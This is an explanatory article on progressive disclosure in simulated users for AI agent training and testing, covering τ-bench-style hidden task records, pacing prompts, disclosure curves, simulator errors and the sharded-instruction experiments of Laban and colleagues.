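# Progressive disclosure in simulated users: releasing task information step by step to train and test AI agents

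## Simulated users and why they hold information back

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to an AI agent. The agent is also a language model, and it carries out the person's requests by holding a conversation and calling software tools, such as a shop's order system. Developers use simulated users to test agents and produce training data for them without hiring people to play thousands of customers. The simulated user receives the complete task before the conversation starts, and the agent receives none of it. Under progressive disclosure, the simulated user reveals the task in parts, so the agent has to ask for what it needs, keep track of the answers and sometimes change its plan. Interface designers used the term first. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) traces it to the Xerox Star office computer and early word processors, where it meant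 hiding advanced controls until someone needed them.

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the job of any conversational simulator as producing a participant's next utterance from the conversation so far and a context for that participant. The context can describe an average member of the public, a persona with listed traits, a famous character or one real individual's history. Applications include recommendation, teaching and interface testing. For agents that use tools, the most important part of the context is the task, which covers what the customer wants done and how much the customer knows.

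Before language models, user simulators, including agenda-based ones, worked from hand-written rules or symbolic goals. Language models made the wording freer and more varied, but they also brought unrealistically cooperative simulated users, which Ni and colleagues list among the open problems. A cooperative customer who can see the whole task will tend to recite it, so the simulator has to be designed to hold information back.

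### A jacket in the wrong size

Take a customer who bought a jacket in size M and wants to exchange it for size L. The customer knows their own name and postcode but not the order number. If L is sold out, they would like a refund to a gift card. The full description that the simulated user receives, and that the agent never sees, is the hidden task record. Each piece that the simulated user can release separately is an item, and here there are seven:

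- the request: exchange a jacket from an earlier order
- the size the customer has: M
- the size the customer wants: L
- the customer's name
- the customer's postcode
- the order number: **unknown to the customer**
- a refund to a gift card, **only if L is sold out**

The order number counts as an item even though the customer doesn't have it, because the customer can still say "I don't know", and the agent then needs another way to find the order. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "Known Info" and "Unknown Info" separately in its scenarios for simulated users. The gift card is a conditional wish. If size L is in stock, the customer has no reason to mention the card, and the conversation can end well without it.

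The release rule determines which items the simulated user may reveal at a given turn. It can be a line in a prompt or ordinary code. *InfoPO* (2026) includes it in the simulated user's guidelines as an entry headed "Progressive disclosure", which limits each answer to what is necessary at that point.

### What each party can see

Besides the simulated user and the agent, the setup includes a tool environment, which consists of a database and the functions that read or change it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an influential test of this kind, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders.

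The agent can read the conversation, the shop's policy document and the function descriptions. It cannot see the database directly and learns about an order only by calling a function that returns it. The simulated user can read its own instructions and its conversation with the agent, but not the agent's function calls or their results. The functions are ordinary Python code, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result, but the simulated user's wording can change from run to run.

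This limited view keeps the gaps in the customer's knowledge real. If the simulated customer could read the order record as the agent retrieved it, the customer could supply the order number. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes software that removes tool calls, raw tool results and the agent's private reasoning from the transcript before each turn of the simulated user. The software also swaps the roles, so that the model playing the customer receives the agent's messages as the other speaker's.

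Huang and colleagues give some simulated users private functions, such as one that confirms a refund request in the user's own app. The agent cannot call these functions, so it has to ask the user to call them and wait for the result.

### Scoring a run and learning from it

A trajectory is the full record of one run: the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, in order. Huang and colleagues print one in which a customer wants a refund for the cheaper of their ballet tickets but cannot remember the seat. The agent asks for an email address, then finds the account and an order with two tickets, at $190 and $150. It asks the customer to confirm the request through the app, and then refunds the $150 ticket. Up to that point, the trajectory contains three customer messages, four tool calls by the agent and one private call by the customer.

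To judge whether a run succeeded, Yao and colleagues use a final-state check, which compares the database at the end with the state that annotators worked out beforehand for the task. In the jacket example, if L is sold out, the order should now have the status "return requested", the refund should be set to go to the gift card, and nothing else in the database should have changed. The course of the conversation doesn't affect the result of this check. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as a price, so a second check searches the agent's messages for it, and a run has to pass both.

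The method is fast and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by returning an item without first getting the customer's explicit agreement. The check also requires a single correct end state. If the record did not mention the gift card, one simulated customer might accept a refund to a credit card when L was unavailable, another might keep the jacket, and no single end state would be correct for both. The record therefore has to include the conditional wish from the start, even though the customer may never voice it.

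Trajectories can also train agents through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good trajectories and train a model to reproduce the agent's side of them. Huang and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters work through their tasks, kept more than 9,000 trajectories that passed verification, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on those. The usual procedure scores the model only on the agent's words and tool calls. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* describes masking the user's messages and the tool results, which the model reads as context but is not trained to produce. Training reduces the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the agent's tokens alone, where a token is a word or fragment of a word. A model can therefore learn to ask questions from this data only if the agent in the data asked some.

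In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts instead of learning from model answers. A program scores the outcomes, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Huang and colleagues start from their fine-tuned model, run each task four times, and keep for this stage only the tasks that the model solves in some attempts and fails in others, because their method learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task. Withheld information affects training through the score, since an agent that never finds out which size the customer wants will usually leave the database in the wrong state. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies this effect by varying only how much of the user's reply reaches the agent during training.

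### The same request, told at once and told gradually

In the two runs below, the jacket customer deals with the same shop. Size L is sold out in both, and the agent must get a clear yes from the customer before it changes anything, as in the shop of Yao and colleagues.

| Stage | Full disclosure | Gradual disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The customer gives name and postcode and writes: "I'd like to swap my jacket, size M, for an L. I don't have the order number. If L is sold out, please refund me to my gift card." | The customer writes: "Hello, I'd like to exchange a jacket." |
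| Account | The agent looks up the name and postcode. | The agent asks who the customer is, gets a name and postcode, and looks them up. |
| Order | The agent goes through the customer's orders and finds the jacket. | The agent asks for the order number. "Sorry, I don't have it." The agent goes through the orders instead. |
| Size | The agent checks the stock and finds no L. | The agent asks which size the customer wants. "An L." It checks the stock and finds none. |
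| Fallback | The agent already has the customer's answer. | The agent reports the problem and asks what to do. "Then I'd like a refund to my gift card." |
| Consent | The agent describes the return and asks for a yes. The customer agrees. | The same. |
| Final state | Return requested, refund to gift card. | The same. |

A final-state check gives both runs full marks, but they differ considerably as training data. In the full-disclosure run, the agent asks one question, to get the consent that the policy requires. In the gradual run, it asks five. One of those is poor, since the agent could have found the order without asking the customer, but a competent shop assistant would ask the other four. The gradual run also lets the agent discover a fact for itself, since the customer never mentions size M because the agent can read it in the order.

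An agent that receives the whole task in the opening message has little need for conversational skill. It doesn't have to notice missing information, carry an answer from one part of the conversation to another, or revise its understanding of what the customer wants. When L turns out to be unavailable, the full-disclosure agent follows an instruction it already has, while an agent given the task step by step has to abandon its plan for an exchange, go back to the customer and make a new one. An agent could finish thousands of full-disclosure tasks and get little practice at any of this. Reinforcement learning on these tasks has a similar problem, because an extra question cannot improve the result when the first message contains everything.

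Yao and colleagues made this complaint about the tests available in 2024, which gave the agent "all the information upfront". Such tasks are still in use, and they give agents decent practice in handling tools. In one single-message task from Huang and colleagues, the user requests a bank transfer and gives the customer, account, payee, amount and day. The reference solution has ten tool calls, several of which depend on earlier results, and no questions to the customer. A single-message task can also test whether an agent notices a gap, and the agent's instructions in these runs allow it to stop and name the missing detail. But there is no customer to reply, so the trajectory ends with the question and the agent gets no practice in using the answer.

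### Missing details and later requests

A simulated user can hold back a detail that the agent needs for the current request, such as the size, or a whole further request. For example, the jacket customer might ask the agent to cancel another order once the refund is settled. The agent already had all the information it needed for the refund, and no question about the jacket would have revealed the cancellation.

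*ToolTurns* (2026) simulates the user with one model and two prompts, and the agent's last action determines which prompt runs. If the agent sent the user a message, the model answers from the withheld details, such as dates, places and names. If the agent declared the job finished, the model writes a follow-up request.

Leaving details out of a request tests whether an agent notices what information it lacks and gets it from the right source. In *MultiVerse* (2026), annotators wrote requests with something left out, such as the new time of a family dinner. Its 199 multi-turn validation tasks contain 268 hidden items, with a median of one per task. The simulated user answers direct questions about those items and declines other questions, so the agent can't get facts from the customer that it should look up with its tools, such as the jacket's order number. The agent does have to learn about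 the gift card from the customer, but it has no reason to ask until the stock check finds nothing available.

Later requests require the agent to remember more. When the jacket customer moves on to the other order, the agent should still know who they are. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) produces such conversations by giving the simulated user a large task and having it ask for only one or two subtasks per turn. *T1-Bench* (2026) likewise has agents search, book, modify and cancel within one conversation, where a later step can depend on what an earlier tool call returned.

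A later request can also expose a mistake in work that looked finished. Yao and colleagues print a run in which the simulated customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order and prefers to have "everything addressed in one go". The customer opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges" and then describes only the keyboard. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanges it. When the customer brings up the thermostat, the tool returns an error, because the shop allows only one exchange per order and the agent has just used it. If the opening message had described both items, the agent would probably have put them into one call. Yao and colleagues blame the agent for the failure, since the shop's policy requires it to collect every item before making the exchange. The customer had agreed to the keyboard exchange without knowing about that rule, as most real customers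 would.

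## The hidden task and the prompt that tells a user to reveal it slowly

In the simplest design for progressive disclosure, the developer puts the whole hidden task record into the model's prompt, adds a few lines about pacing, and leaves the choice of what to reveal at each turn to the model. No other software tracks which items remain unsaid. For example, the instructions for the simulated customer with the keyboard and the thermostat included both exchanges from the start, along with a rule against revealing everything at once. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench this way in 2024, and later simulators have copied their prompt, in some cases word for word.

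### A task with one correct outcome

In τ-bench, the hidden task record is a short paragraph that addresses the model simulating the user as "you". In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Davis should mention the two requests together. If the shop can do only one of them, Davis prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear what each would save. Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The only correct outcome is a return of the water bottle, and the agent must also tell Davis two sums, $54.04 and $41.64.

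Most of this detail takes choices away from the simulated user, because the final-state check needs a single correct ending. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the wording, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity, such as a missing payment method. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and went back to the ones that agents rarely or never solved. Even so, when they read 40 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

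In the same style, the jacket customer's prompt could read:

> You are a customer talking to a shop's assistant. Your name is Ana Ruiz and your postcode is 60614. You bought a jacket in size M and want to swap it for size L. You don't have the order number. If L is sold out, you want a refund to your gift card. You are friendly and don't write much.
>
> - Write one customer message, then wait for the reply.
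> - Tell the assistant only what it needs right now.
> - Don't make anything up. If the assistant asks for something that isn't written here, say you don't know or can't remember.
> - Once you have what you came for, send the stop signal and nothing else.
> - Use your own words instead of copying these instructions.
> - Sound natural and stay in character.

A trial run would probably expose a gap in the prompt. Suppose the shop has no L in the original black but has one in green, and the agent offers it. The prompt doesn't specify whether the customer would accept another colour, so one simulated customer might take the green jacket while another asks for the refund. The annotator would have to add a line about colour and run the task again.

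### Six rules and the failures they prevent

The rules above paraphrase those of τ-bench, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full. The limit of one message at a time keeps the model from writing the agent's part too. A language model continues whatever text it has, and a shop assistant's reply is a plausible continuation of "I'd like to exchange a jacket". Simulators can still make this mistake. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) train a simulated user with reinforcement learning and give it no reward for a conversation in which it switches from user to assistant mid-message.

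The release rule is a single sentence: "Only provide the information that is necessary for the current step." It is meant to stop the simulated user from giving too much information at the start, but the model playing the user can't see the agent's tools, so it has to guess what the current step requires. A customer contacting a shop about a jacket follows the rule by waiting to be asked for a name and postcode, but could also justify opening with them, since shops usually ask for both.

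The rule against inventing information uses order numbers as an example. If the simulated user made one up, the agent would look for an order that doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else, and the run could fail for a reason unrelated to the agent. Later designs back up this rule with separate checks.

The stop signal is a fixed string that ends the run and starts the scoring. Without it, the two models could keep thanking each other until they reached the limit on the agent's actions, which τ-bench sets at 30. The simulated user has to send the signal in a separate message. In an example from Shim and colleagues, an agent reads back the details of a flight from Dallas to Newark and asks the simulated customer to confirm. The customer says yes and adds the stop signal to the same message, so the conversation ends before the agent can book the flight.

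If the simulated user copied its instructions, the agent would see the annotator's own text, with every condition spelled out. Paraphrasing also makes each run of a task slightly different, and Yao and colleagues use this variation to test consistency. Their GPT-4o agent solved about 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts.

The last rule is to keep the conversation natural and the personality consistent. Personality can also affect the pace, since a "very brief" customer will tend to reveal less per message. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, adds technical-support calls about mobile phones. One of its two personas, a retired librarian who is nervous about technology, makes the link between personality and pace explicit with the line "You only share information when specifically asked."

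### Where the rules conflict

The simulated customer reveals an item when a step needs it (the release rule) and ends the conversation when its goal is met (the stop rule). An item that no step calls for can therefore stay unsaid. This does no harm if size L is in stock, since the gift card doesn't matter then. But if L is sold out and the agent refunds the original credit card without asking, a customer who waits for a question may accept the refund and leave, which makes the final state wrong. The agent should have asked, but the simulated customer also failed to say what it wanted.

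When a simulated user rephrases its task in its own words, it can change the facts. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents EHR-ChatQA, in which agents answer questions from hospital databases. Its prompt tells the simulated user to use its own words but, a few lines later, forbids replacing "180 days" with "six months". The replacement sounds natural, but it covers a slightly different period and may give a different count of patients.

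Natural conversation can also lead the simulated customer to make up details. If the agent asks whether the jacket was tight across the shoulders, a real customer would know. The prompt doesn't include this information, so the simulated customer has to either invent an answer or claim not to remember.

Sometimes the task conflicts with the general rules. Davis is told to mention two requests together but also not to reveal everything at once. The release rule may also explain why the keyboard customer, who wanted both exchanges handled together, first described only one.

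### How later prompts changed the pattern

Some later work kept the rules but changed the task description. Shim and colleagues adapted the prompt to MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking trains, hotels and restaurants. Their version still includes the warning not to make up an "order id", although a restaurant booking doesn't have one. *LOGIGEN* (2026) keeps all six rules almost unchanged but puts the customer's identity and the task in separate blocks. *τ²-Bench* divides the record further, into the reason for the call, known information, unknown information and task instructions, so that it can state what the customer doesn't know instead of just leaving it out.

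Other prompts changed the release rule. The guidelines in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tell the simulated user to "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." This is stricter than the τ-bench rule and easier to apply, because the model no longer has to judge what a step requires. It also makes the outcome depend more on the agent's questions. An agent that never asks how the customer would like the refund may never hear about the gift card. *ToolTurns* also ties disclosure to the agent's questions, but it lets the simulated user add its own preferences, as long as it doesn't attribute to the agent or the tools any fact that hasn't appeared in the conversation. In a test with a single correct end state, a new preference could make the task impossible to score.

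*InfoPO* keeps a rule that the simulated user gives only necessary information. It adds that the user must not stop until it has expressed every requirement, and must not "end prematurely just because the agent seems helpful". *InfoPO* also uses ColBench, where an agent writes code for a user whose wishes it has to discover. The prompt there instead tells the simulated user to volunteer further relevant information if the agent is making good progress.

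Shim and colleagues handle part of the disclosure outside the prompt. A second model call records which items the simulated user has conveyed so far. If the simulated user tries to stop early, another call adds the missing items to its last message. This makes the agent much less likely to fail for lack of information, but the simulated user can hold back for ten turns and then recite the rest at the end.

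### Measuring the pace

A curve can show how quickly a simulated user reveals its task. Suppose the hidden task record has N items, and let Rᵢ be the set of items that the user reveals in its i-th message. The disclosure curve is

C(t) = |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₜ| / N,

the share of all items that have come out by the user's turn t. The union means that an item counts once, however often the customer repeats it. The jacket record has seven items, and the two conversations in which L was sold out give these values:

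| Customer's turn | Front-loaded dialogue | C(t) | Gradual dialogue | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all seven items | 1.00 | the request | 0.14 |
| 2 | agrees to the return | 1.00 | name and postcode | 0.43 |
| 3 | (conversation over) | 1.00 | doesn't have the order number | 0.57 |
| 4 | | 1.00 | size L | 0.71 |
| 5 | | 1.00 | refund to the gift card | 0.86 |
| 6 | | 1.00 | agrees to the return | 0.86 |

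The curve's final height is the dialogue's coverage. The gradual dialogue's curve ends at 6/7 because the customer never mentions size M. Both runs end in the correct state, so a curve that ends below 1 isn't necessarily a fault.

The values depend on how the designer divides the task into items. If name and postcode were one item, the gradual curve would be at 0.33 after two turns instead of 0.43. The values also depend on the agent. If the agent replied to the opening by asking for the name, postcode, order number and size in one message, the curve for a perfectly obedient customer would jump to 0.71 at the second turn. Curves for two simulated users are therefore comparable only if both users talk to the same agent about the same tasks.

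### Whether the instruction works

In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) plotted disclosure curves for people and for models that listen and speak. They gave five of these models, with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, 100 goals from SpokenWOZ, a set of recorded conversations between people. A typical goal is to find a hotel with free parking, book it for seven people and then ask for a museum's phone number. Every model talked to the same voice agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini. An item counted as disclosed as soon as it came up, even with the wrong value, so that the curves would measure only timing.

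The people revealed their items gradually over the whole conversation. The speech models tended to reveal theirs in the first few turns and add little after that. SpokenUS, a simulator with 3 billion parameters trained on 39,430 task dialogues, closely matched the human pace. By the third turn it had revealed 49% of its items, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a speech model of the same size.

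The team then told Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to give only one or two details per turn. The new curve nearly matched the old one, and both levelled off within five turns. Lee, Pyo and colleagues conclude that a simulator learns people's pacing from human dialogues and that an instruction can't simply impose it.

That conclusion is broader than the test behind it, which used one small model and one instruction. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was a weak simulated user in other respects too. Although it hurried to release information, it conveyed every required item in only 36% of its dialogues, against 82% for SpokenUS. A model that struggles this much with its role may ignore many kinds of instruction, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large current model would do. The human curve also comes from conversations with human operators, who may have asked different questions than GPT-4.1-mini did. The comparison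 between the two simulators is firmer because both faced the same agent.

A second small model had similar trouble. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 9B, a text model, 100 MultiWOZ goals and told it to reveal each one gradually. A judge model scored how closely the opening messages resembled a real user's, and information pacing averaged only 1.30. Shifting the model's internal activations with a "role vector" raised that score to 3.08 on the same goals. The model could evidently write a more restrained opening, but the instruction alone hadn't produced one. The test covered only the first message, which corresponds to C(1), so it doesn't show how the model would have paced the rest of the conversation.

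The evidence for larger models is less direct. *TRACER* (2026) collected annotators' reasons for judging simulated customers to be non-human, and information overload accounted for 78.2% to 87.2% of cases with Gemini and Doubao models. Gul and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the models they prompted to act as users, kept to its task but wrote unusually polished and exhaustive messages. Only 10.2% of its conversations passed as human with at least one of three detectors, compared with 71.8% for the simulator they trained. But the detectors respond to wording as well as pace, and neither study compares the same large model with and without a pacing rule.

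Training on human messages doesn't guarantee that a simulator will reveal information at a human pace either. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write the user's side of real chats with AI assistants. UserLM-8b varied how much it revealed per turn and repeated itself more, while simulators based on GPT models tended to mention each piece of information once. But when *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested UserLM-8b on customer-service tasks, the model gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per turn as real people did. General chats may be poor training data for such tasks, since people asking a chatbot for an essay rarely need to give an order number. SpokenUS, by contrast, had trained on dialogues much closer to its test.

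The pace at which a simulated user reveals information can also affect the agent. Lee, Pyo and colleagues compared agents on 84 goals, using only dialogues in which the simulated user had conveyed every item, and scored how accurately the agent had recorded the details by the end. The score, F1, combines the share of recorded details that were right with the share of required details that the agent recorded. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini and reading transcripts scored 86.8 when the simulated user was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which front-loads its information, and 73.8 when it was SpokenUS. An agent running on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored about 62 with both. The 13-point gap can't be attributed to pace alone, because SpokenUS also splits phone numbers across turns and corrects itself, which makes its messages harder to follow.

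### When the simulated user holds back too much

The simulated user in EHR-ChatQA runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and has a dozen rules to follow. It must start with a short, broad question, share its goals "gradually, one or two sentences at a time", and, before ending the conversation, ask the agent to double-check the answer. A second model call inspects each draft message and can send it back for rewriting. After the conversation ends, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads all of it. If the simulated user has broken its instructions, the software discards the run and starts again with a note on what went wrong.

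Lee, Chay and colleagues counted the errors that led to these re-runs:

| Error by the simulated user | Share | What the jacket customer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted conditions | 41.8% | never mention the gift card, although L is sold out |
| Premature ending | 19.5% | stop as soon as the agent reports that L is sold out |
| Deviation from the instructions | 15.6% | ask to exchange a second item |
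| Wrong conversational style | 15.4% | recite the whole task at once, or write like an AI assistant |
| Other | 7.7% | confirm the wrong order |

The first two kinds make up 61.3% of the total, and in both the agent never receives something it needs. Front-loading accounts for only part of the 15.4% for style. This simulated user, which was instructed to go slowly, caused far more re-runs by leaving information out than by giving it too early. Without the re-runs, many of these conversations would have counted as failures for agents that had no way to succeed.

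The percentages are shares of the errors and don't measure how often a conversation went wrong. The model that checks the conversations also makes mistakes. Lee, Chay and colleagues read 100 of its verdicts and found that it had rejected acceptable behaviour in 10% of cases and missed a deviation in 9%. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the checker can see the correct database query and the simulated user can't. For example, the checker may reject the word "hypertension" when the query lists particular diagnosis codes. Some of the omissions and deviations in the table may therefore be ordinary paraphrases.

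Repairs were also unreliable, because correcting one error could introduce another. Lee, Chay and colleagues attribute this to the number of constraints the model had to satisfy at once. In the jacket example, a customer who forgot to mention the gift card might get a note about the omission and then, on the next attempt, mention the card in the opening message along with everything else. Lee, Chay and colleagues expect such errors to decrease as affordable models get better at following instructions.

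Giving the model fewer decisions may also help. *τ²-Bench* reports that its simulated users had an error rate of 40% in the shop tasks and 47% in the airline tasks, where they are guided almost entirely by written instructions. The rates of critical errors, which made the task impossible to complete, were 12% and 13%. In the phone-support tasks, the overall error rate was 16%, and the critical error rate was 6%. The simulated user in these tasks has functions for checking and changing the state of its own phone, so it can look up the answer when the agent asks whether airplane mode is on. The phone tasks differ from the others in other ways too, but *τ²-Bench* attributes the lower error rate to the tighter limits on what the simulated user can do.

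## Splitting a complete instruction into pieces released one per turn

When a prompt only asks the simulated user to reveal information gradually, the model playing the user still controls how much it reveals, and it often gives too much or too little. A stricter design splits the task into pieces beforehand and releases at most one per turn. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call this sharded simulation and call each piece a shard. They used it to test whether a language model does worse on the same task when the instructions arrive gradually. The final version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and was one of two papers to win the top award there (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

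### From one question to a set of shards

The raw material is benchmark questions with known answers. One comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Laban and Hayashi split it into five shards:

1. the question: how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. the fight is with his sister
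3. he makes 20 snowballs an hour
4. he wants 60
5. 2 melt every 15 minutes

The answer is five hours, because melting cuts his net output to 12 an hour. A model that answers after the fourth shard, without the information about melting, will get three hours.

The conversion has four steps. First, a language model picks out the segments of the question that each carry one piece of information, and the software drops any question with fewer than three segments. The model then rewrites each segment as something a person might say, so that it makes sense on its own, and puts the overall aim first.

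The third step checks that nothing got lost. A model answers the original question ten times, the shards as a bullet list ten times, and the same list in shuffled order (with the first shard left in place) ten times. The question survives only if both lists do nearly as well as the original, where P is the average score:

P(list) ≥ 0.8 × P(original) and P(shuffled list) ≥ 0.8 × P(original)

Finally, two team members read every surviving set and edit, merge or reject shards. This takes one to three minutes per question.

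A valid set of shards has five properties:

- Together, the shards contain everything needed for the answer.
- The first shard states the overall aim.
- The other shards make sense in any order.
- Each shard carries as little as possible, so that there are as many shards as possible.
- The wording stays close to the original.

The jacket customer's request splits easily, because each of its seven items can become a shard:

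1. "I'd like to exchange a jacket from an earlier order."
2. "The jacket I have is a size M."
3. "I want a size L."
4. "My name is Ana Ruiz."
5. "My postcode is 60614."
6. "I don't have the order number."
7. "If the size I want is sold out, please refund me to my gift card."

The seventh shard doesn't name the size, because that would reveal the third shard. With one shard released per turn, the disclosure curve can rise by at most 1/7 per turn. It also tends to reach 1, because the customer keeps going through the list. In a long enough conversation, the customer mentions size M even though the agent has already seen it in the order, and mentions the gift card even if L is in stock.

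### One turn of the conversation

The simulated user, played by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, sees all the shards and the conversation so far. It opens with the first shard. After that, it chooses the shard that best fits the conversation and rewords it lightly. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the user should answer that he makes 20 snowballs an hour.

GPT-4o-mini, with another prompt, then sorts the tested model's reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal, a hedged reply or an attempt at an answer. If the reply is an attempt, the software extracts just the answer, such as "3 hours", and scores it. After a wrong answer, the user moves on to another shard. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or no shards remain.

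The model under test is scored on its best attempt, so it has up to five chances when the question is split into five shards, compared with one when it receives the whole question at once. Laban and colleagues deliberately did not warn the model that the first message is incomplete, because they wanted to see how models behave by default.

Best-attempt scoring wouldn't work for the jacket. A wrong guess about snowballs has no effect except that it stays in the conversation, but an agent that exchanges the jacket for the wrong size has changed the order. Yao and colleagues' shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent couldn't fix the mistake on a second attempt.

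### Fifteen models on six tasks

Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 sharded instructions for each of six tasks and ran 15 models on them, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked through each instruction ten times in each of three conditions, which came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. Two further conditions covered only two models and the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Laban and Hayashi give these average scores for the five conditions:

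| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | the original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | all the shards as a bullet list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | at most one new shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | one new shard per turn, plus all the earlier ones again | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | a sharded conversation, then all the shards in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

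The concat condition, which gives the model all the shards in one message, is the main control. It tests whether rewording the task explains the loss, since a clumsy rewrite could drop a fact or make the task harder to read. Across the 15 models, concat scores average 95.1% of full scores. Some of this agreement is built in by the 80% filter, which removed questions whose shards worked badly as a list. Even so, the wording can't account for a gap as large as the one between concat and sharded.

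The control doesn't show why gradual conversations lower performance. The model has to combine facts from several messages, but it also reads its own earlier replies and may answer too soon. The snowball condition mostly removes the need to combine facts across messages by repeating all the earlier pieces each turn, yet it closed less than a third of the gap between full and sharded for GPT-4o-mini and less than a fifth for GPT-4o.

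The introduction of Laban and colleagues puts the overall fall at 90% to 65%. Their published scores don't reproduce those averages. The means over all the models that attempted each task are:

| Task | What the model writes | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | calls to software functions | 90 | 89 | 51 |
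| Math | the answer to a word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | a summary with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The better-known figure, an average relative loss of 39%, follows from these scores. Every model's average score fell, and strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. The same was true of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their replies were about a third longer than the others', and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

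In a seventh task, Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and unlike in the other tasks, neither model got worse. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. This suggests that giving an agent a new request after it finishes one should do less harm than adding a late detail to the current request. Tool use may matter too, since EnvScaler, a system that generates environments for training tool-using agents, showed no drop in scores under gradual disclosure.

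### Lost ability and lost reliability

A model's average score could drop because it can no longer solve some questions, or because it now solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues compare the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile score, roughly how well the model does in a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

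When instructions were sharded instead of given in full, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same sharded instruction were about 50 points apart. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability, since they can still do the task but tend not to recover from a mistake early in the conversation.

On right-or-wrong tasks, the measure is biased towards counting a decline as lost reliability rather than lost aptitude. A question that a model solves in six runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If the model used to solve it every time, the entire decline counts as lost reliability, though one could just as well say that the model has become worse at the question. Best-attempt scoring also raises measured aptitude in the sharded condition. Separating aptitude from reliability does show that most of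 the questions remain solvable, which matters for anyone hoping to fix the problem through training.

Laban and colleagues identify four behaviors in the conversations that lead to the failures. Models propose complete answers too early, filling in missing details with assumptions. They then keep those answers and patch them, which makes later answers longer and messier. They focus on the first and last messages and neglect the middle ones. They also write too much.

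Simple remedies did little to help in sharded conversations. A system prompt warning that the user would probably give incomplete instructions over several turns raised scores by about 1%. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points on full instructions. In sharded conversations with both models at zero, unreliability was still about 30 points, because a single different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

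### How artificial the conversation is

The simulated user reveals a shard whether or not the model has asked for anything. A good question can influence which shard comes next, but a model that asks for Jay's speed and target together gets only one of them. A model that guesses wildly still gets the next fact. Sharded simulation therefore measures how well a model handles information that arrives in pieces, but it is a poor measure of how well the model finds out what it needs. Other designs release an item only when the agent asks for it.

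The simulated user is also unusually passive. A real customer told "Jay needs three hours" would probably make clear that the answer was wrong, and might add that some of the snowballs melt. The simulated user may mention the melting in the same tone as any other fact.

The shards are as small as the team could make them, and people rarely talk that way. Laban and Hayashi cite a study in which people recreated complete instructions through a chat window and gave everything at once 34% of the time. To test whether fragment size mattered, the team divided each of 31 complex instructions into anywhere from two to eight shards. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with a single message to 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the number of shards hardly matters, but that fits GPT-4o-mini, which levelled off early, better than it fits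 GPT-4o.

They also expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because people misunderstand, change their minds and sometimes never supply a necessary fact. They may be right, but real users also give more information at once and object to mistakes, which should help. The experiment had no human users, so it can't show which effect is larger.

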